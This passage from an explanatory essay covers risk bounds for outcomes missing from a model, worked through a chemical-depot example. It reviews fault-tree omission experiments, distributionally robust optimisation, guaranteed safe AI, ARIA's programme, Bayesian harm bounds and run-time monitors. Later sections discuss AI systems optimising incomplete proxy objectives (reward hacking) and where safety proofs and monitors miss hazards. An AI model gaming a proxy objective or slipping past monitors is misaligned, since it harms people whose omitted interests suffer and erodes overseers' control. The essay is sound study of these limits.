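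The guidance acknowledges that screening and bounding work only for known omissions, and it leaves unknown ones to other methods, such as safety margins. It doesn't require a general ε. The closest thing to one is a suggested floor of 1 in 100,000 for the joint probability of several human errors in the same accident sequence. The floor is partly meant to cover connections between errors that the analyst didn't model, such as an operator falling ill.

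The tsunami that struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011 is an example of a known omission. The International Atomic Energy Agency's final report, quoted in The Japan Times (2015), found that the plant had weaknesses "not fully evaluated by a probabilistic safety assessment". According to the International Business Times, the agency also reported that a method applied between 2007 and 2009 had predicted a magnitude-8.3 earthquake off Fukushima and a tsunami that could reach the plant. The actual earthquake was magnitude 9. Because people had already thought of this outcome, a thorough completeness review could have caught the omission.

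The Byron plant in Illinois came closer to a true surprise in January 2012, when one of the three phases of its outside power supply broke. The transformers kept feeding unbalanced power to the safety equipment, which the NRC attributes to "a design vulnerability this event revealed". The backup diesel generators started only when operators disconnected the faulty supply. According to the NRC, a few more minutes' delay could have damaged the seals of the reactor's coolant pumps and let coolant escape. A phase broke again at the same station four weeks later, so treating such events as independent would be rash.

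Near misses like this can reveal a missing scenario before it causes a disaster. The NRC has reviewed American plants' operating experience for near misses since 1979, according to its *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*. The depot could do the same by recording strange smells and unexplained stains as well as leaks and fires. Several unexplained incidents, each of a different kind, would be a reason to raise ε even if none had caused harm.

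### What people overlook when a list is incomplete

If the owner can't get ε from records or analysis, they might ask experienced engineers how much the list leaves out. Experiments suggest that the engineers' estimates would be too low. In *Fault Trees* (2012, reprinted from 1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied how people use diagrams that sort the things that can go wrong into branches.

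Their diagram showed why a car might fail to start. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief or vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". One group saw the full diagram and estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Other groups made the same estimates from a version with three of the named branches removed. The causes on those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so that branch should have gained everything the first group had assigned to the missing three, but it gained far less.

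| Who judged, and which branches were missing | Share "all other" should have had | Share it got |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople; starting, ignition, mischief | 0.468 | 0.140 |
| Laypeople; battery, fuel, engine | 0.611 | 0.227 |
| Car mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 0.441 | 0.215 |

In the first row, people answered almost as if the missing branches had never existed. With the full tree, people gave "all other problems" a share of 0.078. Dropping three branches and rescaling the rest to add up to 1 would raise that share to 0.128 with no thought about what was missing, and the actual answer was only slightly higher. The mechanics did better, but they still accounted for only about half of what they should have.

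Later researchers have mostly argued about why this happens. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, compare three explanations. People may not think of causes that the tree doesn't show. They may be unsure where a cause belongs and assign it to one of the remaining branches, for instance by counting a flat battery as a fault in the starting system. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes.

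These explanations have different implications for the depot. If people misfile causes, the low share for "all other problems" partly reflects how they understand the labels, so the experiments exaggerate how much people overlook. If people trust the tree, their answers are reasonable, since a professional's list usually includes the main causes. The same trust would be dangerous in a safety review, where the reviewer must find out whether the list can be trusted.

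Smithson describes experiments, run with Yiyun Shou, that support the first explanation, that people judge by what comes to mind. They showed people a sample of English words ending in "ak", then asked how many such words there are. About 78% of common "ak" words end in "eak", and people whose sample included some "eak" words gave higher estimates than people whose sample had none. Likewise, an engineer who has just read a list of leaks and fires may think mainly of more leaks and fires.

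The car experiments give a reason to distrust a low ε that rests only on someone's impression that the list looks complete, but they don't show how far the owner should correct an expert's ε. The shares in the table were too low by a factor of two to three, but the missing branches were large and familiar, and the experimenters knew what was on them. Nobody knows whether the same factor applies to dangers that no one has recognised.

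### Which systems could have a defensible ε?

A statistical bound can support a small ε for a system that repeats the same short task many times under the same conditions, with someone checking every result. A manufacturer could switch a relay three million times and confirm that it always ended up fully open or fully closed. That would support an ε of one in a million per switching, as long as the design and the conditions of use stay the same. A fixed version of a computer program can also accumulate millions of trials quickly, but the bound no longer applies if users start making new kinds of requests, especially if some of them are trying to break the program.

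The depot is a harder case because the records support an ε of 0.0003 if the depots are independent and people notice every unlisted outcome, but 0.14 if such an outcome would affect all the depots at once. With losses capped at 1,000, the smaller ε adds about 0.3 to the upper expected loss and the larger adds about 140. The owner can narrow that range by finding out what the depots have in common.

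A new plant, or an AI system with a new policy, has no relevant record yet. The best hope of a low bound is then a barrier that works whatever goes wrong behind it. Suppose unlisted releases have a probability of at most 0.0003 a year, and a containment wall has held in 300 varied tests. By the rule of three, the wall's failure probability is at most 0.01. Multiplying the two bounds gives at most 3 in a million a year, at a combined confidence of about 90%, with far fewer than a million trials.

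But the second number has to hold for *unlisted* releases, and the tests covered only releases that somebody had thought of. A gas that corrodes the wall would invalidate the calculation. The protection that distance provides depends less on the cause of a release, so storing the powder far from any houses would protect the neighbours from many releases that nobody has imagined, though not from one that travels through the groundwater.

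## What does a fixed outcome space do to robust optimisation and safety proofs?

A robust optimiser picks the action with the best worst case, and a safety proof shows that the worst case stays within a limit. Both cover only the outcomes in the model. An unlisted harm makes the estimated worst-case loss too low, and it may also lead a robust optimiser to choose an action that makes the harm worse.

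### Which outcomes can an ambiguity set include?

*Distributionally robust optimisation* chooses the action a that minimises

the maximum, over all p in P, of E_p[loss(a, x)],

where x is the uncertain outcome and P is the *ambiguity set*, a set of distributions of x. The maximum is the upper expected loss of action a, so a credal set can serve as an ambiguity set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey the field and trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. They define an ambiguity set as a family of distributions "on a common measurable space", which means that all its members share one outcome space.

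Many ambiguity sets contain every distribution within a chosen distance, the *radius*, of a *nominal* distribution, which is usually the recorded frequencies. The distance measure determines whether the worst-case distribution can give positive probability to a listed outcome that has never occurred. Suppose a company's records show 97 normal years, 3 years with a leak and none with a fire. The nominal distribution then assigns probability 0 to a fire, so its *support*, the set of outcomes with positive probability, is {normal, leak}.

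One common measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of p from the nominal distribution q:

Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)).

If p gives a fire any probability, the term for fire divides by 0 and the divergence is infinite, so no radius is large enough to include p. The upper expected loss is about 1 with a radius of 0.05, and it can't exceed 10, the loss from a leak, at any radius. Fires therefore never affect the answer, even though the owner has listed them with a loss of 100.

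*Total variation* gives a different result. It measures the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. With a radius of 0.05, up to 0.05 of probability can shift from a normal year to a fire, so the upper expected loss is 0.3 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.3.

Love and Bayraksan, in *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, say that an outcome "pops" when its nominal probability is 0 but the worst-case distribution gives it a positive probability. They prove that only the outcome with the largest loss can pop. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) likewise concludes that the worst-case and nominal supports can differ by at most one outcome. If the owner adds the toxic gas to the list, with a loss of 1,000 and a recorded frequency of 0, the gas pops instead of the fire. With no new data, the upper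 expected loss rises from 5.3 to 50.3 under total variation but doesn't change under the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

| Ambiguity set | Can it give probability to a listed outcome that has never occurred? | To an unlisted one? |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler, modified χ² or J-divergence ball | No | No |
| Total variation, Hellinger, χ² or Burg entropy ball | Yes, but the worst case adds only the costliest | No |
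| Wasserstein ball | Yes, at a price that rises with distance | No |
| All distributions with a given mean or variance | Yes, if the mean or variance still fits | No |
| All distributions on the outcome space (the vacuous set) | Yes | No |

The Burg entropy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with p and q swapped. An outcome with nominal probability 0 then adds nothing to the sum, so it can receive positive probability. Kuhn and colleagues note that most research on total variation uses a restricted ambiguity set, which keeps only distributions within the nominal support. The distributions in that set would also leave out fires.

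Love and Bayraksan suggest avoiding divergences that can pop outcomes when the list comes strictly from observation. If every outcome on the list has occurred, there is nothing to pop, so avoiding these divergences has no drawback. Love and Bayraksan find popping more useful when experts have added outcomes that nobody has observed. Before the first accident, the toxic gas could get onto the list only if an expert added it.

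More data doesn't help with an outcome missing from the list. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard large-sample formula sets the radius at χ²/(2N), where N is the number of observations and χ² is a percentile that depends on the number of listed outcomes. With 10,000 depot-years and three outcomes, the radius for 95% confidence is 0.0003. Adding a fourth outcome would raise it only to 0.0004. As N grows, the radius shrinks to 0 and the solution approaches the best one for the true distribution of the recorded variables only.

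### Reaching unseen points along the listed axes

When outcomes are numbers, a *Wasserstein ball* can include distributions that give probability to values nobody has recorded. Kuhn and colleagues compare two distributions to two piles of sand. The Wasserstein distance, in its simplest form, is the smallest average distance the sand has to travel to turn one pile into the other.

Suppose an outcome is the number of litres that leak in a year, and each litre costs 0.1. The recorded average is 3 litres and the largest leak on record is 100. With a radius of 2 litres, the ball includes a distribution in which one year in a thousand has a leak 2,000 litres larger than the records would suggest, since 0.001 × 2,000 = 2. The upper expected loss is

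0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

This allows for much larger leaks than anyone has seen, and the owner doesn't have to list them one by one. But every point in this outcome space is a number of litres, so two years with the same leak are the same point, even if the groundwater is clean in one and polluted in the other. If the radius is at least as large as the greatest distance between two listed points, the ball contains every point mass on the listed space, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) explains. The problem then becomes ordinary robust optimisation, which plans for the worst listed point.

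The owner can add pollution as a second axis, but then has to decide how far apart two levels of pollution are. Suppose each unit of pollution adds 50 to the loss and none appears in the records. If one unit of pollution is the same distance as one litre, the worst case uses the whole radius of 2 along the pollution axis, and the upper expected loss is 0.3 + 50 × 2 = 100.3. If one unit is the same distance as ten litres, the upper expected loss is 0.3 + 50 × 0.2 = 10.3. The owner can't determine from the leak records which of these distances to use.

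### Caution about fires can help or harm the groundwater

Now suppose the owner also chooses the depot's throughput t, in hundreds of drums a week. Each unit of t earns 250 a year, and the law limits the yearly probability of a fire to 0.004.

The engineer estimates the probability of a fire at 0.001t, so the owner chooses t = 4. A more cautious owner allows for a *parametric* error, a wrong number for an outcome already in the model. If the true probability could be as high as 0.002t, the largest permitted throughput is t = 2. This owner gives up 500 a year in income in case the engineer's estimate is too low.

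The model also contains a *structural* error, because it leaves out groundwater pollution, which costs 50t² a year. Reducing t from 4 to 2 cuts that loss from 800 to 200. Leaving aside the small expected losses from leaks and fires, the yearly result is:

| Throughput | Income | Loss if pollution costs 50t² | Net result | Loss if pollution costs 800/t | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
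| 2 | 500 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 100 |

With a pollution loss of 50t², the owner's caution about fires unintentionally saves 600 and leaves the depot better off by 100. Such cases do not show that robust decisions generally protect against whatever the model leaves out.

The last two columns reverse the result. Suppose drums rust while waiting in the yard and so pollute the ground. A lower throughput then keeps them there longer, and the pollution loss is 800/t. The same precaution doubles that loss from 200 to 400 and leaves the depot worse off by 700.

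The ambiguity set is identical in both cases, so the owner can't use it to tell which case applies. Caution about a listed danger helps with an unlisted one only if the same action reduces both. Doing less may often reduce both, since many harms grow with activity, but the owner needs to know something about the site to rely on this.

### What happens to variables the optimiser ignores

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied a general version of this problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the objective they give an AI system includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so as the system increases the listed attributes, it takes resources from the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which optimising the incomplete objective for long enough makes the person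 worse off without limit.

Suppose the depot has twelve hours of staff time a day to divide among moving drums, preventing fires and protecting groundwater. An optimiser whose model includes only drums and fires will allocate no time to groundwater, because the model assigns no benefit to an hour spent there. Making the optimiser robust to uncertainty about fires moves hours from drums to fire prevention, but still leaves none for groundwater.

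The result depends on this competition for resources. It doesn't apply where an omitted attribute improves along with a listed one, as happened when the pollution loss was 50t². Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to do better: let the objective refer to the whole state of the world, or let the person keep revising the objective. The first again needs a list of attributes, and the second needs the person to notice the harm.

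Later work suggested that the problem is more general. In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues called a substitute objective "unhackable" if improving it can never make the true objective worse. They proved that when a system can choose any policy, including random ones, a substitute can be unhackable only if one of the two objectives is constant. Jacek Karwowski and colleagues showed in 2023 that stopping the optimisation early can avoid the harm, but their method needs an upper limit on how far the substitute is from the true objective. The depot's owner would have to estimate that limit without knowing what the substitute leaves out, much as with ε.

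### Proofs about a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, cite all three of these results when they warn that a safety requirement may have to be very accurate if a capable system optimises against it. Their paper nevertheless argues that developers of dangerous AI systems should provide quantitative guarantees, because tests alone can miss serious failures. They call the approach *guaranteed safe AI*, and it has three parts:

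- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can check.

At the depot, the system might be a program that sets the throughput. The world model would include the probability of a fire at each throughput, the specification would limit that probability to 0.004, and the verifier would prove that the program never exceeds the limit.

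The definition also requires the world model to cover all future effects "relevant to the safety specification", and to overestimate them where feasible. If the specification concerns only fires, the model can leave out groundwater and the proof is still correct. But if it requires that nobody come to harm, the model must cover every route to harm, and no one can check it against a complete list of them.

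Dalrymple and colleagues allow for errors in the world model with a simple calculation. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system is safe for n steps according to the model. The probability that the system is safe in the real world is then at least

(1 − ε)^n.

For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. The probability of harm could be lower than 0.63, because the calculation counts every error in the model as a failure, although many errors would do no damage. But the proof guarantees very little over a thousand steps unless ε is much smaller. A guarantee of 0.99 needs an ε of about one in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing that ε is this small would take 300,000 independent steps without an error in the model, with someone able to recognise an error at every step.

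The formula also assumes that ε bounds the chance of an error at each step *given no earlier error*. If ε bounds only the overall chance at each step, the errors could fall in separate runs, and we can guarantee only that the system is safe with probability at least 1 − nε, which is 0 in this example.

Like the bound for a residual outcome, (1 − ε)^n is valid for errors that nobody can describe. It requires only a value for ε, which the proof doesn't provide.

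### Knightian uncertainty in ARIA's programme

The guaranteed safe AI paper calls for world models that handle both ordinary probabilities and *Knightian uncertainty*, which is uncertainty to which one can't assign definite probabilities. Credal sets are one way to represent it. For example, a model could list several ways a person might behave, and the verifier would have to prove safety for each of them. The person's reasons could remain unknown, just as the causes of a leak can, but the model would still have to include the behaviours themselves.

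ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has the same requirement. In 2024 Dalrymple asked for a framework that would combine Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty "within one monad", a construction from category theory that specifies how to chain uncertain steps together. He wanted it to work for infinite, even infinite-dimensional, state spaces. He wanted researchers to build a general language rather than fix a list of the kinds of things in the world. Human experts working with AI assistants would then use that language to write a model for each application.

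Much of the programme has changed since then. Nora Ammann, its current director, rewrote Dalrymple's thesis in May 2026, explaining that AI had progressed faster than expected and that international agreement on the original plan had become less likely. ARIA had moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for mathematical modelling and verification, and the first applications would be in cybersecurity. The new thesis still calls for both kinds of uncertainty, and it names "imprecise probabilistic models" as a step beyond ordinary probabilistic ones.

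A language that can describe any state space would let the owner add groundwater to the model without starting again, but the owner would still have to think of it. As AI takes over the work of proving, trust comes to rest on the specifications and assumptions that humans have to check, so Ammann's version proposes tools to help reviewers find edge cases and hidden assumptions. These tools may well help the depot more than a better theory of imprecision would, because a reviewer who asks what happens when the powder gets wet can add the missing outcome.

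Ammann's version is also meant to support scientific models in fields such as ecology and macroeconomics, where the causal structure is uncertain. For these fields, it suggests that verifiers might have to check a model for consistency instead of correctness. A model of the depot that omits groundwater would pass that check.

### When the true theory is missing

Another approach is to learn the world model from data and plan for the most dangerous theory that still fits them. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out when this gives a valid upper bound on the probability of harm.

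Suppose the members of a committee hold different theories, one of which is true. Averaging their predictions can hide a danger that only one member sees. For example, the owner may be considering keeping the powder outdoors. Under theory A, which has probability 0.9 after the data, the powder is inert and the probability of harm is 0.001. Under theory B, which has probability 0.1, wet powder gives off toxic gas and the probability of harm is 0.3. The weighted average is about 0.03, but a cautious owner uses theory B's 0.3.

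Bengio and colleagues drop the least plausible theories, because using the highest prediction of harm from every conceivable theory would forbid almost everything. They keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. With α = 0.05, theory B stays, since its probability of 0.1 is more than 0.05 × 1. They prove that if α is below δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at every step. As long as it does, the highest prediction in the set is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

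The proof holds only if a true theory has a positive prior probability. If nobody has thought of theory B, its probability stays at 0 and the bound for keeping the powder outdoors is 0.001.

Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing and the observations are independent, the learner's belief will converge on the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth. This convergence doesn't restore the bound on harm, because "closest" refers to predictions about the observations. No theory can be closer than one that gives exactly the right frequencies of normal years, leaks and fires, even if that theory assigns probability 0 to groundwater pollution.

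Their experiment shows that caution reduces reward even when the true theory is among those the agent considers. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions, and a reward above a certain threshold causes an explosion. The agent assigns equal probability to 2^10 = 1,024 theories, one of which is true. A 95% guarantee therefore needs an α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. With α close to 0, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. With larger values of α, the agent earned more, up to a point, and caused more explosions.

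The approach helps when the owner has thought of a harm but can't measure it. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory about whether harm occurs with a theory about whether anyone records it. As long as the recording works, no data can separate them, so a cautious learner with a small enough α keeps both. Likewise, an owner who includes a theory in which throughput pollutes the groundwater will keep it despite years of clean records, because those records are just as probable if the pollution goes unnoticed. Averaging over the theories would also keep this one, but the cautious rule uses its prediction of harm in full.

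Bengio and colleagues list bounds based on partial theories as an open problem. Like the hypotheses of infra-Bayesianism, these theories would not have to describe everything.

### What critics say, and three replies

Critics of safety proofs for AI, including Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, argue that a proof applies to a mathematical model and can't establish that the model matches the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree. They write that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic to humans also depends on facts about human cells. They also mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs about the software were correct, but the models left out these properties.

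A proof can nevertheless make a system much harder to break. Ammann's thesis cites a programme by the US defence research agency DARPA in which formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attack on real machines, one of them a crewed helicopter. The attackers' success elsewhere shows that the remaining risk lies largely outside the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that any AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This is only partly convincing, because success at a plan requires a good model only of what the plan depends on, and the side effects may lie outside that model. Someone can run a depot reliably, and predict its deliveries and profits well, without ever modelling the groundwater. Dalrymple and colleagues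 are more convincing when they add that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least makes them explicit.

Defenders can also make the model deliberately pessimistic, which is called *over-approximation*. The owner could assume that everything in the yard reaches the neighbours every year, instead of modelling each way a chemical might escape. If the depot is still safe enough under this assumption, the proof covers leaks, floods, theft and routes that nobody has imagined. The total amount of each chemical limits the harm, and the owner can work out that total by counting drums. But the toxic gas forms only when the powder meets water, so it isn't on the inventory. The owner could include everything the stored chemicals might turn into, but the model might then be so pessimistic that no depot could pass.

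A second reply is to restrict where the system operates. Dalrymple limited the programme's early applications to phenomena that are "known in principle", and excluded problems where scientists lack a solid shared understanding or can't make detailed enough measurements. A self-driving car, for example, might operate only on certain roads in certain weather. The depot's owner could operate only with the chemicals, quantities and weather conditions that occurred in the 10,000 recorded depot-years. The old records then remain relevant, and so does their bound on unlisted outcomes that people would have noticed.

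The restriction works only for conditions that someone thinks to write down. An owner who limits the number of drums and the temperature but not the humidity may still let rain reach the powder.

### Which missing variables can monitoring reveal?

The remaining reply is to combine an alarm, like the one on the pressure gauge, with a safer fallback for when the alarm sounds. Ammann describes a main controller, a *run-time monitor* and a backup controller, with a proof that covers all three together. The monitor checks whether incoming observations fit the model.

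A missing variable can set off the monitor only if it changes a sensor reading by more than the model allows. Suppose corrosion raises the yearly probability of a leak to 0.2 at each of the company's 500 depots. The engineer's upper bound of 0.05 allows an average of at most 25 leaks a year, but there will now be about 100. If the depots are otherwise independent, an alarm set at 45 leaks would almost never sound while the engineer's bounds hold, and would almost certainly sound in the first year of this corrosion. Corrosion that raises the probability only to 0.05 won't set off the alarm, but the engineer's bounds already allow for it.

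| Missing variable | What the sensors show | Can the monitor reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrosion that raises the probability of a leak to 0.2 | About 100 leaks a year instead of at most 25 | Yes, after many leaks |
| Rain coming through the roof | Humidity above the limit in the model | Yes, possibly before any gas forms |
| Toxic gas, with a gas detector on site | A reading that the model rules out | Yes, but only once the gas is there |
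| Toxic gas, with no detector | Nothing until the neighbours complain | Too late for the first accident |
| Groundwater pollution, with no monitoring well | Nothing | No |

The second row is the most useful case, because the monitor can respond to the humidity without anyone knowing about the gas. This works only if the model includes a limit on humidity for some other reason, such as protecting the electrical equipment. Dalrymple suggests paying particular attention to the statements a safety proof depends on, which would include statements about humidity only if the proof used them.

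Monitoring also works less well as the credal set gets wider. An observation counts against the model only if it is improbable under every distribution in the set. For any record of listed outcomes, the vacuous set contains a distribution that makes that record certain, so no such record could set off the alarm. An owner who widens the bounds to guard against parametric errors therefore makes structural errors harder to detect. One remedy is to use a wide set for the worst case and a narrower one for the monitor, and accept more false alarms.

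The backup also needs assumptions. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a backup system that satisfies a smaller set of safety rules under weaker assumptions about the road. Stopping gently at the roadside is a good fallback because it is safe in many situations that nobody has listed. At the depot, the obvious fallback is to stop all deliveries and turn on the sprinklers. This makes sense if leaks and fires are the only dangers, but the water would soak the powder and release the toxic gas.
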